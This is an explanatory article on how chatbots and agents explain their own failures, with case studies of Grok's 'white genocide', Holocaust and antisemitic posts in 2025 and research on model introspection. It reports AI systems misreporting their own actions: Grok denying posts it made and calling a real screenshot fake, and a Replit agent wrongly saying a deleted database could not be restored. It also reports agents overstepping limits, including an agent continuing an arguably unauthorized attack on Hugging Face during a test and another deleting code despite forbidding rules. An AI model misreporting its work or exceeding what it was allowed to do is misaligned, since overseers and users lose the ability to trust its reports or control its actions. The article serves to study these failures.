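# What chatbots and AI agents said about their own failures, and what was later found

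## How a chatbot answers when asked why it failed

When a chatbot such as ChatGPT makes a mistake, many users ask it to explain what went wrong. They do the same with agents, which are language models that use tools to take actions such as running commands or sending messages. A self-explanation is what an AI system says, whether or not it was asked, about what it did wrong and why. In 2025 and 2026, journalists, customers and onlookers on social media often quoted self-explanations as evidence of what had happened, in cases ranging from offensive posts to deleted databases.

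ChatGPT referred Richard Murphy, who writes the blog Tax Research UK, to articles on his own blog, and he asked whether they existed. According to Naked Capitalism's *Richard Murphy Gets ChatGPT to Describe How It Inherently Makes Shit Up* (2025), ChatGPT replied each time that the article did not appear to exist, and that "a thorough search" of the blog's archives had found nothing. When Murphy asked why it had cited the articles, it told him he was right to challenge this, and that it had "generated plausible-sounding article titles and publication dates" to suit the theme.

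Murphy could check the first statement against his own archive. The reply alone doesn't show whether ChatGPT had searched anything. The reason it gave is a fair account of how language models invent references in general, but a model could write it from its training data without any information about what happened in this conversation. Answers like this mix statements of very different reliability, and comparing them with logs, recovered data or a proper investigation can show which parts are true.

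### What the model reads and what it writes

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, the software picks one, usually with some randomness, and the computation runs again with that token added. The model's input is the context window, which is all the text it can read when it writes an answer. In a commercial product, the window begins with the system prompt, a set of instructions from the developer or operator, followed by the transcript of the conversation. An agent's window also contains the commands it issued and their output, and a bot with web access has search results in its window.

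When a user asks "why did you do that?", the question is added to the end of the conversation, and the model continues the text with a likely answer. No separate routine looks up the cause. Some models write out reasoning first, but the same process generates that reasoning.

Because of this randomness, a chatbot can give several explanations when asked the same question. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on self-explanations, notes that the same model with the same input can give different answers and different accounts of them, and warns against treating a single run as definitive. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Can't Control His AI* reported that Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, gave at least three conflicting accounts of its own suspension in August 2025. Randomness can also contribute to the failure itself. Suppose an agent's model gave a harmless command a 70%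 probability and a destructive one 30%, and the destructive one was selected at random. Part of the true explanation is then chance rather than a motive, however well the model knows itself.

How well a chatbot can explain a failure depends heavily on where the user asks. An agent questioned in the session where it failed usually still has the instruction, the command and the error message in its context window. In a long session, some of these may be lost, because many products use context compaction, which replaces earlier parts of the session with a summary so that it fits the window. Grok on X has much less to work from. It answers in a new thread, where the window may hold the user's post, the system prompt and whatever a search returns. The posts that caused the trouble may be missing, and the search results may be mostly other people's theories about them.

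The AI Weirdness blog post *ChatGPT will apologize for anything* shows ChatGPT explaining failures that never happened. In a fresh conversation, the blogger complained about bad advice on when to plant radishes, which ChatGPT had never given. ChatGPT apologized and gave a specific, sensible explanation. It said it had used generic "after-last-frost" timing, which suits tomatoes or beans better. ChatGPT also took responsibility for releasing dinosaurs in Central Park and listed the steps it was already taking to contain them.

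This is usually called confabulation, which means giving a sincere-sounding account made up to fit the question, without knowledge of the real cause. The term comes from neuropsychology. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) describes patients with certain brain lesions who give coherent, confident and false reasons for what they did, and who believe them. Healthy people also confabulate. In work by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in 1977, subjects gave plausible reasons for preferring one item to another that had little to do with how they had chosen. "Confabulation" suits language models better than "lying" because people who confabulate aren't lying, but all we can safely say of a model's account is that it sounds sincere.

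### Does the model have access to its past?

People began arguing against asking chatbots to explain themselves soon after ChatGPT was released. *How to Get an AI to Lie to You*, an early piece by Ethan Mollick in the newsletter One Useful Thing, argued that a chatbot has no way of knowing what its decisions were, so asking it to explain them guarantees a false answer. Mollick had asked for chess ratings of fantasy characters and then for the reasons behind them, and got nonsense designed to look plausible. A LessWrong post, *AI chatbots don't know why they did it*, says that a chatbot immediately forgets its thought process and afterwards writes the kind of justification a person would write.

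A chatbot can usually draw on some of its earlier computation within a session, so "no access to its past" is too strong if taken literally. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which compute internal vectors for each token at each layer and cache some of them. The model uses these cached vectors, as well as the words themselves, when it processes later tokens. So when an agent explains a command it issued twenty lines earlier in the same session, it can still use some of the computation behind that command. It loses this access in a new thread. It also loses it when compaction replaces the earlier text with a summary, because the model then computes new vectors from the summary.

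Experiments can test whether models use this access. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, showed a model a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but forced the reply to be a random word such as "bread". When they asked whether it had meant to say that, the model typically called the word an accident. The researchers then reran the exchange and planted the internal pattern for "bread" among the model's activations from before the forced word. This time Claude Opus 4.1 accepted the word as its own, so its answer depended on its earlier internal state as well as the visible text. But it also made up a story about why bread had come to mind. In a companion test, Opus 4 and 4.1 detected a planted concept only about 20% of the time under the best settings, and the paper calls the capacity "highly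 unreliable and context-dependent".

Later work on open models suggests the same. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) found that models can report when someone else has written words into their replies, using a mechanism that becomes active only just before they have to make the judgment. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) planted a concept in the cached first turn of a conversation with a Qwen model, removed the interference, and asked the model whether anything had been planted. When asked plainly, the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.3%, compared with 0.2% when nothing had been planted. When the prompt also included a document on how a model might read its own earlier states, the probability was 39.9% with a planted concept and 0.8% without one. The model's inner layers carried a signal of the planted concept even when it answered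 no, but the last few layers weakened that signal. In a larger Llama model, the same document instead cut accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%.

A chatbot may therefore have the information even when its answer denies it, and changing the prompt can reverse the answer. The chatbot has some access to this information within a session, but a given answer may not use it. All these tests also concern a single planted concept or a few forced words, which is very different from asking a chatbot why it deleted a folder.

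### The question shapes the answer

The question "Why did you ignore my instruction?" assumes that the instruction was in the model's context window and that the model disregarded it. Models often fail to reject such premises when they are false. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) tested models on questions containing false factual claims and varied how strongly the wording assumed the claims were true. With the most strongly worded questions, models failed to challenge between 37% and 70% of the false claims, even with explicit reasoning switched on.

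Pushback has a similar effect. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) had six models judge whether statements were truthful or deceptive, then put the models under false pressure to reconsider. On average, they gave up a correct answer in 19.4% of trials and switched to a correct one in 6.1%. The user's mood matters too, at least for models trained to be warm. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that models given extra training in warmth had error rates 11 percentage points higher than the original models when the user stated a false belief, and 12.1 points higher when the user also expressed emotion. Someone who has just lost a month of work is upset and quite possibly mistaken about what happened, which are conditions that make these errors more likely.

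None of these experiments asked about the model's own failures. *Did you lie?* (2026) comes closer, asking models about bad habits that nobody had trained into them. A Llama model confessed to four of these habits, including inventing citations, in 17.5% to 20% of its answers to the relevant questions. Two Qwen models did so in at most 2.5%. The rate of false confessions seems to depend a good deal on the model.

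A model that fluently admits a fault can also have poor judgment. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, asked six models to match three handwritten exam answers to writers aged 17, 28 and 45, then told them the correct matches and asked what had led to their choices. One model cited its own stereotyping in 68 of 114 explanations. When given no hints about where the texts came from, that model had the lowest accuracy of the six, at 23% (guessing would give one in three), and the highest average stated confidence, at 88%.

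### Edwards's argument and the reply to it

The best-known statement of the skeptical case is Benj Edwards's August 2025 article in Ars Technica, "Why it's a mistake to ask chatbots about their mistakes". Edwards cited two recent examples, Grok's suspension and a coding agent from the company Replit that wrongly told a user he could not roll back a deleted database. He argues first that a chatbot has no consistent self to question. "Grok" or "ChatGPT" is the name of a system that generates plausible text from training data, a prompt and whatever its tools fetch. What the model has learned about AI systems comes mostly from text older than the product it now runs in. Commercial assistants also combine several components, and the model that writes the answer may have no information about the filter that blocked a reply or the service that stores the backups. Finally, when a user's question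 expresses worry, the chatbot tends to give an answer that matches that worry.

This seems clearly right about the rollback. Whether a hosting platform keeps old copies of a database depends on the platform, so the model can only guess unless the documentation is in its context window or the agent checks.

But a model can summarize a log that it can read. It can answer "Which commands did you run after I told you to stop?" without introspection, and a different model with the same transcript could answer equally well. Edwards's title is too sweeping for questions like that. One limitation is that the answers can be incomplete. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compared agents' reports with their logs across 5,115 sessions and found that a report mentioned on average 9.4% of the actions taken. The typical session had 59 actions and the typical report contained four claims, so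 reports inevitably left out most actions. Still, a report can leave out the one command that matters even if every sentence in it is accurate.

The record in the context window can also be wrong. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (Yan, 2026) reconstructs 30 public incidents with coding agents. In one, the software around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, added a false note to the agent's input that the user or a formatting tool had changed some files, with an instruction not to mention it to the user. A sub-agent flagged the note as a probable attack. An agent that relied on the note would have misreported who changed the files, even though it made nothing up.

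*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that reading a model's explanation of one decision helped another model predict its next ones. This held for every model tested, and for the best of them the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. But some explanations did not match the model's later choices. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to drive straight on, citing a principle of not taking active measures, then chose to swerve when the researchers swapped the genders of the pedestrians. The results give some reason to take a model's description of its general tendencies seriously, but less reason to trust its account of a particular failure, written afterward for an angry customer.

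### Four kinds of claim, four verdicts

A single answer can be right about one thing and wrong about another, so each claim in it has to be considered separately. For example, a small museum might use an agent to remove duplicate scans from its photo archive and find a folder empty the next morning. When asked, the agent writes that it ran a delete command on the folder of 1950s negatives, that all 2,140 scans are gone for good, that the duplicate-finding program had wrongly marked the whole folder, and that the agent went ahead without asking because it was anxious to finish.

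The statement about the delete command is an act claim, which concerns what the system did. It is confirmed, because the museum's command log shows that exact command at 2:14 a.m. "Gone for good" is a damage claim, which concerns what was lost and whether anyone can recover it. It is contradicted, because the storage company keeps deleted files for thirty days and the archivist restores all of them. The statement about the wrongly marked folder is a cause claim, which concerns what outside the model led to the failure, such as an instruction, a bug or a setting. Only the program's maker has the records that would settle it and hasn't released them, so the claim is unverified, meaning that evidence could exist but is not public. The statement about anxiety is a motive claim, which concerns the system's own state or reasons. It is untestable, because logs and backups contain no evidence for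 or against it.

The pairing in this example is for convenience. If the maker published its records, they could confirm or refute the cause claim, and a log showing that an employee deleted the folder would disprove the act claim. Motive claims can also have a checkable part. "I never saw the instruction" is false if the instruction was in the context window, though its presence there doesn't show how much weight the model gave it.

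*What a tiny arithmetic transformer taught me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains why most claims about motive remain untestable. During an OpenAI test of hacking ability, an agent noted in its written reasoning that an attack on the outside company Hugging Face was arguably unauthorized, but continued. One could conclude that success mattered more to it than the boundary. Had it stopped, one could have concluded just as plausibly that it understood and respected the boundary. To test either explanation, a researcher would have to change the relevant state inside the model and see whether the behavior changed, much as Anthropic did with "bread", but outsiders can't do that to a closed commercial model.

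### What can serve as a check

Recovered data is the clearest check, because restoring a database disproves a claim that it was permanently lost. Command logs are nearly as good for checking what an agent did, provided they are complete. Status displays are less reliable. In another of Yan's cases, a user of Google's Gemini CLI wrote 14 rules forbidding dangerous commands, and the tool listed all 14 as active. The agent still deleted a branch of the code twice, and a contributor to the project reproduced the fault. Yan separates what a user reports, what a log records, what the software's maintainers explain and what the researcher infers, and doesn't count repeated copies of one account as extra support. By that standard, the cause is firmly known in few of the 30 episodes. Reading the source code confirmed the mechanism in three, and a maintainer confirmed it in one.

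A published system prompt shows which instructions were in force, but not whether any of them caused the failure. Some company statements also give evidence about the cause. In July 2025 xAI explained a run of bad Grok posts in a statement that the software developer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced. This statement is much better evidence than a chatbot's guess because xAI reported "multiple ablations and experiments", which means changing or removing parts of the instructions to see which ones produce the behavior. The company also quoted the lines it held responsible.

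A postmortem (a developer's or operator's written account of an incident and its causes, made after investigation) comes from an interested party. Its writers have access to the system, but they also have customers to reassure and sometimes lawsuits to consider, and they decide which tests to run and which results to publish. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) observes that when incident reports stay inside the developer, outsiders can neither analyze the failure nor hold the company to account. A company's statement deserves more weight when it goes against the company's interest, or when users can reproduce what it describes, than when it merely closes the matter.

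### Which failures become public

American law requires airlines to report accidents to the aviation regulator. There has been no general requirement to report AI failures, so the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of them, describes its contents as "public incidents", meaning those notorious enough for the popular or research press to cover. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, argue that news coverage favors incidents that are novel or emotive, center on a human story, or do measurable harm. They instead collected more than 183,000 transcripts posted on X and found 698 incidents in six months. They trusted share links most, because these open the original conversation and users cannot alter it. Screenshots can be altered and may leave out the question that produced the answer, and both sources include only exchanges that someone chose to post.

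Incident records can capture very few chatbot failures. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates that in 2025 chatbots gave undesirable responses in about 4 million American conversations where the user showed signs of suicidal planning. A search of the OECD's incident monitor for physical or psychological harm from chatbots that year came down to three individual cases. These figures give only a rough idea of the gap, because the first counts bad responses and the second counts documented harm.

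Published examples of self-explanations are probably skewed toward dramatic and false ones. People are more likely to share and report on an agent's statement that "I panicked" than on an accurate list of the commands it ran. A claim that later proves false also leads to a second news story, which a claim that holds up rarely does. Published cases can therefore show that a certain kind of claim has failed, and often how, but they can't be used to estimate how often it fails.

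## Grok on its own instructions, May 2025

On Wednesday, May 14, 2025, Grok began replying to people who tagged it on X with comments about "white genocide" in South Africa, a conspiracy theory that white farmers there are victims of organized racial killing. Many of the replies began on topic. When a user asked how many times HBO had changed its name, Grok said twice since 2020, then switched abruptly to farm attacks and "Kill the Boer", a song from the struggle against apartheid. *Elon Musk's AI says it was 'instructed by my creators at xAI'* (Nolan and Smith, 2025) quotes that reply and another that explained a message from Pope Leo XIV in terms of the video game Fortnite before turning to South Africa. CNN's *Elon Musk's Grok AI chatbot brought up 'white genocide' in unrelated queries* includes a reply in which Grok made the same switch while talking like a pirate. Many of the replies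 had disappeared from X by late that afternoon.

People suspected Elon Musk, who owns xAI and grew up in South Africa. According to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Says 'Unauthorized Modification' Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy*, Musk had shared a video of roadside crosses the day before, with a claim that each one represented a murdered white farmer. Users asked Grok whether this was true, and it replied that the crosses commemorate farmers of any race.

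### What Grok said about the cause

Grok gave some of its explanations unprompted. In a thread about a congressional hearing, a user asked whether Robert F. Kennedy Jr. spreads misinformation. *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Faces Backlash Over White Genocide Claims* (Thompson, 2025) reports that Grok wrote an equivocal paragraph about Kennedy and then added, "I'm instructed to accept white genocide as real". In a screenshot in Defector's *Elon Musk's Idiot Chatbot Goes Full Boer*, someone asks Grok "Are we fucked?" and Grok mentions a genocide "which I'm instructed to accept as real based on provided facts".

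When users and reporters asked, Grok often blamed xAI. It told one user that it was "instructed by my creators at xAI" to address the topic, according to AFP's *Musk's xAI blames 'unauthorized' tweak for 'white genocide' posts* (2025). It told Fortune's Nolan and Smith that the instruction conflicted with its "core design" and had overridden its usual attention to relevance. Its answer in CNBC's *Musk's Grok AI chatbot says it 'appears that I was instructed'* (2025) was more tentative. Grok cited X posts and news reports about its own behavior as evidence, and said the likely source of the instruction "aligns with Elon Musk's influence".

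The most specific account came from a screenshot posted by Zeynep Tufekci, a Princeton professor and New York Times columnist, in which Grok gave what it called the verbatim text from its system prompt. The text included instructions to "accept the narrative of 'white genocide' in South Africa as real" and to reflect this in responses "even if the query is unrelated", while acknowledging the complexity of the issue and staying skeptical of mainstream narratives that dismiss the claims. Landymore notes in *Grok AI Claims Elon Musk Told It to Go on Lunatic Rants* that Tufekci pointed out Grok might have hallucinated all of this.

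Grok also gave explanations that fit none of these. It told one user that it had not been instructed to accept white genocide as fact, and in the same thread it attributed its earlier statement to "specific user-provided facts". When CNN asked, it said the root cause was its failure to move away from a wrong topic once it had introduced it. On Thursday it told Mediaite that a fine-tuning update (extra training of an existing model) had given too much weight to the embeddings, or internal numerical representations, of the "white genocide" topic (*Elon Musk's Grok AI Can't Stop Talking About 'White Genocide'*, 2025).

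### What xAI confirmed

xAI posted its explanation late on Thursday, after ignoring reporters' questions for more than a day. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduced it in full. At about 3:15 AM Pacific time on May 14, the company said, there had been an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the Grok bot on X. The change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", which violated xAI's policies and values.

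The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing software, so that the public could review and comment on every change. It said the modification had bypassed its existing review process, and that new checks would stop employees from altering the prompt without review. It also promised a 24-hour monitoring team to catch bad answers that automated systems miss.

Grok's main claim about the cause, that it was acting on an instruction, is therefore confirmed. The confirmation comes from xAI, an interested party, but a company that advertises its chatbot as "maximally truth-seeking" had little to gain by admitting that someone had told it what to say about politics. The speed of the episode also fits this explanation. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* cites two computer scientists who had pointed to the system prompt, because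 editing it is how someone would change a bot's output very quickly without regard for side effects.

The exact wording of the offending lines is unverified. VentureBeat noted that xAI gave no detail about what had changed, and the company doesn't seem to have published the lines since. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reported that xAI made the prompt public, but the version xAI put on GitHub was the one in use after it had undone the change. A year later, PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's spicy mode as a risk* still quoted the same phrases from the original statement.

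Some indirect evidence supports Tufekci's text. It instructs Grok to show complexity and skepticism, and many of the replies had both. In the HBO reply, for example, Grok said it was skeptical of "both narratives". The idea of accepting the genocide as real and treating the song as racially motivated also appears in the Kennedy reply and in Grok's answer to Fortune. But by the time people were asking Grok for its prompt, it could find its own strange replies by searching X, and a prompt reconstructed from those replies would fit them just as well. On Wednesday, users could have tried to settle this by asking for the prompt in many new threads and checking whether Grok gave the same text word for word. Nobody outside xAI could run that test after the company restored the old prompt.

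Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, thought the quoted text wasn't real but described what had "basically happened". Landymore reports Fraser's theory that a separate model, which users never see, had received the instructions and was passing Grok a "Post Analysis" of each conversation. Grok had mentioned such an analysis in several replies. The theory would also explain the odd phrases "provided facts" and "user-provided facts", since a model might mistake text inserted by another component for something the user wrote. According to xAI's statement, the change was made to the response bot's own prompt. This is evidence against Fraser's theory, but the statement is too brief to rule it out.

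It is also unclear whether anyone wanted Grok to raise South Africa in conversations about baseball. The text Grok gave Tufekci includes an instruction to do so. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, had sent Grok a photo from a dog show and received the same talking points as other users. She told the Associated Press, in a story carried by Newsday (2025), that someone had apparently hard-coded the response and mistakenly made it appear far more often than intended. xAI has not confirmed either account.

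### Who gave the instruction

Grok's phrase "my creators at xAI" suggests a company decision, while xAI's phrase "unauthorized modification" suggests that someone acted against the company's wishes, but both could describe the same edit by the same person. A system prompt doesn't normally record who wrote or approved each line, so even a model with full access to the directive would have no reliable way to identify its author. xAI has never named the person. Its claim that the change was unauthorized deserves less weight than its admission that there was a change, because that claim protects the company.

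Grok gave conflicting answers about Musk's role. On Wednesday it told CNBC that Musk's influence was the likely source. On Thursday night, after the statement came out, Marlow Stern of Rolling Stone asked whether Musk was the culprit. Grok said it highly doubted this, since the boss would have no need to sneak around "like some intern". Both answers are unverified. Gizmodo plainly suspected Musk but acknowledged having no proof that he was involved.

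That same night, Grok told a user that "some rogue employee at xAI" had tweaked its prompts. The statement that VentureBeat reproduced doesn't contain the words "rogue employee" and mentions employees only where xAI promises new checks. Yet Reilly's *A 'Rogue Employee' Was Behind Grok's Unprompted 'White Genocide' Mentions* attributed the phrase to xAI on Friday, as did Raw Story. It is natural to infer from xAI's statement that an employee was responsible, but readers came away thinking the company had been more definite than it was.

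### When Grok could read the answer

Grok could be right about the directive without insight into its own workings, because the system prompt was text in its context window. Fine-tuning instead changes the model's internal numbers and leaves no text to read, so Grok could not have observed what it described to Mediaite. xAI's statement also contradicts Grok's account.

| Grok's account of the cause | Reported by | How it fared |
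|---|---|---|
| xAI had instructed it to raise the topic | AFP, Nolan and Smith | Confirmed that a directive existed |
| The prompt contained the text shown to Tufekci | Defector, Landymore | Unverified |
| Nobody had instructed it to accept the genocide as fact | CNN | Unverified, since xAI never said which response the change called for |
| It had failed to move away from a wrong topic | CNN | Contradicted as the root cause |
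| A fine-tuning update had over-weighted the topic | Mediaite | Contradicted |

The Kennedy reply is probably the best evidence that Grok was reading an instruction, because it contains both the misbehavior and the disclosure. The directive was evidently still affecting Grok's output at that moment, and the question had not suggested that there was one. Grok gave its most complete explanation to Fortune, but it said there that the issue "has since been addressed". If so, the instruction was no longer in the context window, and Grok was more likely drawing on other people's posts about what had happened.

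The restored prompt may also explain why Grok reversed itself on Thursday morning, when it told CNBC that it "wasn't programmed" to give answers promoting such ideologies. That may have been an accurate description of the prompt it could read that morning, but it was a misleading answer to what CNBC wanted to know. By Friday, after xAI's statement, Grok's explanation had changed again. The answer that Raw Story quotes follows the company's account almost point by point, including the monitoring team, so it doesn't independently support that account.

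The right answer was also easy to guess without seeing the prompt. Golbeck inferred a planted response from how similar the replies were, and the investor Paul Graham wrote that the behavior looked like the result of a recently applied patch. Grok's tentative answer to CNBC drew on the same kind of public evidence, so its correctness gives little reason to think Grok had any special access.

### The February instruction

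In a similar case in February 2025, X users found that Grok's system prompt included an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". They learned this from Grok itself, according to a report in the AI Incident Database and *Grok's Fixation on South Africa*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

xAI's cofounder Igor Babuschkin confirmed the main points, as Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reported. An employee had pushed the change without asking anyone for confirmation, and xAI reverted it once people pointed out "the problematic prompt". Babuschkin said that Musk was not involved, and that the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't yet fully absorbed xAI's culture. He didn't dispute the wording that users were circulating, and it matches the behavior he described.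 This makes it much firmer than the wording Grok gave in May.

The main difference is that in February xAI stood by the disclosure. In a post that Willison quotes, Babuschkin wrote, "We do not protect our system prompts for a reason". The reason was that users should be able to see what the company asks Grok to do. The instruction was also still in force when users found it. They wanted its text rather than an explanation of Grok's behavior, and copying a sentence from the context window is about the easiest task for a chatbot in this situation.

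Even when Grok quotes its prompt accurately, its answers may have other causes. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) cites tests from April in which Grok no longer repeated its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI said the prompt hadn't changed. The Decoder suspected fine-tuning or some other control. That is plausible, but the tests are not strong evidence for it, because Grok's answers vary from run to run and AFP reported in May that Grok had recently called Musk the likely "biggest disinformation spreader on X".

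Once xAI published Grok's prompts on GitHub, people could read them instead of relying on Grok's account, but the published file was not always complete. When xAI explained Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025, it blamed a prompt line that Willison could not find in the published history, and he criticized the company for updating the files by hand. In August 2026, xAI's GitHub listing still gave November 18, 2025 as the date of the last update. The prompts may not have changed in those nine months, but an outsider can't tell from the listing.

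### The Holocaust remarks

On May 15, the day after the South Africa replies, Grok said it was skeptical of the figure of six million Jews murdered in the Holocaust without primary evidence, because "numbers can be manipulated for political narratives". Extensive primary evidence supports the figure, including Nazi records.

On Friday Grok said this was "not intentional denial" and blamed a "programming error" of May 14. The Independent quotes it as saying that an unauthorized change had caused it to question mainstream narratives, and that a rogue employee was responsible. Mediaite's *Elon Musk's AI Bot Grok Claims 'Unauthorized Change' Led to Holocaust Denial* (2025) also quotes Grok as saying that the problem "was corrected by May 15, 2025". In another reply, quoted by Futurism, Grok said that its Holocaust response had been "nuanced, not skeptical". Grok's own post contradicts this act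 claim, because it used the word "skeptical".

xAI had confirmed that someone changed the prompt on May 14 and that the change concerned a response on a political topic. It had not said that the change told Grok to question mainstream narratives in general, or that it had anything to do with the Holocaust. The Decoder wrote on May 19 that xAI had not clarified whether the two were connected. Some coverage nevertheless credited the company with the explanation. *Grok's Fixation on South Africa* says that xAI attributed the remark to the earlier change. A Guardian article by Kassam (2025), in *Musk's AI firm blames error for its Holocaust scepticism*, names the firm in its headline, while its first sentence says that it was the chatbot that blamed an error.

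Grok's explanation might still be true. The Decoder suggested that the remark, though on another subject, was a side effect of an instruction to distrust mainstream accounts of South Africa. But the only source for that part of the instruction is the unverified text that Grok gave Tufekci, and even that text directs the skepticism at people who dismiss the South African claims.

The dates also fit the claimed cause poorly, because the Associated Press reported that the fixes were made on Wednesday, and Grok made the Holocaust remark on Thursday. The prompt that xAI published that Thursday suggests another possible cause. It told Grok to be "extremely skeptical" and not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media". If those lines produced the remark, the cause was an instruction that xAI had approved. xAI could have tested this with ablations like those it later reported for the July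 posts, but it published none in May, so the claimed cause remains unverified.

Grok had been right about the instruction two days earlier, but that is little reason to believe its explanation of the Holocaust remark. On Wednesday the instruction was probably in its context window. By Friday the instruction had been removed, and xAI's account of the first failure had been widely reported. A chatbot asked to explain a second embarrassing post that week could easily give the same explanation, whether or not it applied. The Express Tribune (2025) reported that even while saying it now agreed with the historical consensus, Grok maintained that there was "academic debate on exact figures".

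## Grok on its antisemitic posts and its suspension, July and August 2025

On Tuesday, July 8, 2025, Grok posted antisemitic replies on X for much of the day. It identified a woman in a screenshot as "Cindy Steinberg", accused her of celebrating the deaths of white children in the recent Texas floods, and added, "that surname? Every damn time". CBS News reported that when a user asked which 20th-century figure could best deal with "this problem", Grok named Adolf Hitler. It also called itself "MechaHitler", a name from the video game Wolfenstein 3D. The accusation was false. NPR found what appears to be the same video of the woman, posted on TikTok in 2021, four years before the floods, and the X account that Grok tagged seems unconnected to her.

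### Sarcasm, an old model, then denial

Grok began explaining its antisemitic posts while it was still posting. *Elon Musk’s AI chatbot is suddenly posting antisemitic tropes* quotes a reply that began "Nothing happened" and said that "Elon's recent tweaks just dialed down the woke filters". The Forward's *Calling itself ‘MechaHitler,’ Elon Musk’s AI tool spreads antisemitic conspiracies* quotes the same post and cautions that Grok might only have inferred what a correct answer would be. Grok had recently given the opposite answer to a user who accused xAI of changing its code to make it biased, replying, "No code was changed for bias". The blogger thezvi collected that exchange in *No, Grok, No*.

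Grok also made claims about what it had meant. It told users on X that the surname remark was "a cheeky nod to the pattern-noticing meme". It described "MechaHitler" as "pure satire" in one reply and as a "sarcastic jab" in another, quoted in FOX 7 Austin's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok makes antisemitic posts on X*. These claims can't be tested, but they are hard to reconcile with other posts from that day, including one in which Grok defended its Hitler answer with "Yeah, I said it" and called it the truth.

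After the Hitler post disappeared, Grok called it "an unacceptable error from an earlier model iteration" and condemned Nazism "as Grok 3". xAI later contradicted this explanation, saying the problem had nothing to do with the underlying language model. The next model, Grok 4, was not due until Wednesday.

By Wednesday morning Grok was saying, "I didn't make any antisemitic comments yesterday or ever", according to CNBC's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI chatbot denies that it praised Hitler* (2025). This was contradicted by the many people who had seen the posts and by Grok's own account, which had acknowledged "inappropriate" posts on Tuesday. When CNBC asked about the posts, Grok gave a more defensible answer, that it had no direct access to its post history and could neither confirm nor deny making the statement. If it had no such access, it also had no basis for denying the posts.

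Grok had also denied one of its own posts two days before the Hitler posts. Early on July 6, a user asked it for evidence that Musk had dealings with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, and Grok answered in the first person, as if it were Musk. Spitfire News' *Now Grok is lying about its own posts* (2025) reports that Grok first apologized "for the slip". Almost a day later, the post vanished from X, and Grok began telling users that the screenshot was fabricated, because "I don't respond in first person as Elon". The journalist Kat Tenbarge had a screen recording of the original post.

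In both denials, Grok reasoned from a general belief about itself to a particular event. It argued that the screenshot must be fake because Grok doesn't write as Musk, and that it can't have praised Hitler because its design is respectful. Deleting the posts probably made such denials more likely. While the Epstein reply was still up, Grok could presumably read it in the thread. After it was deleted, a user's description had to outweigh what the model had learned about how Grok normally behaves. Deletion can't be the whole explanation, because Grok admitted to other deleted posts when it called them sarcasm or an error. How much of the original post a user quoted may also have mattered.

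### xAI's explanation

xAI posted its account on Grok's X page overnight between July 11 and 12. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reported it at the time, and a Dutch web page, *groks instructies*, reproduces the technical part. At about 11 PM Pacific time on July 7, xAI said, an update changed code "upstream" of the bot, which seems to mean software that prepares the bot's input before the language model reads it. The update added a set of retired instructions to that input. They remained in force for 16 hours, and xAI switched the bot off on X at about 3:13 PM on July 8.

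The retired instructions described Grok as "maximally based" (internet slang for outspoken regardless of who objects) and allowed it to make jokes. After running ablations, xAI blamed three lines. The first described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The second was an instruction to understand a post's tone, context and language and reflect them in the response. The third was "Reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging", with a warning not to repeat what the post already said.

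When someone tags Grok under a post, Grok reads the thread, which may be full of abuse. The instruction to match the thread's tone then makes an abusive reply more likely, and the instruction to be engaging makes a refusal less likely. Grok's reply joins the thread, and the next user can build on it. xAI said that these lines led Grok to prioritize earlier posts in the thread, "including any unsavory posts", and to reinforce whatever leanings users had already brought out in it. Thezvi suggested that a model reading its own extreme output may also predict more of the same.

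*Asking Grok (2026)* analyzed 169,137 pairs of prompts and replies on X and found that users made 79.8% of their requests inside existing threads, so Grok usually had a thread it could mirror. *@GrokSet (2026)*, a collection of such exchanges, includes one in which a user swore at Grok while asking why a dead animal's feet twitched in boiling water. Grok explained the chemistry correctly, in equally foul language. This harmless example of the mirroring xAI described makes the company's account easier to believe.

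The account also fits the Hitler answer well. The user who asked the question was commenting under a post by Andrew Torba, founder of Gab, a social network popular with the far right, and NPR reports that neo-Nazi accounts goaded Grok into worse posts. But Engadget noted that some of the Nazi references came without prompting, and those are harder to explain as Grok echoing users.

Grok's remark about "woke filters" was therefore partly correct. xAI confirmed that Grok had received new instructions, one of which was to worry less about political correctness. But Grok described this as a deliberate change by Musk, whereas xAI said old code had come back by accident. Neither Musk's personal role nor the removal of any filter is confirmed. Grok could have based the remark on the instructions in its context window, or on Musk's July 4 announcement that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly",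 which users had been discussing all weekend.

### How much of xAI's account is checked

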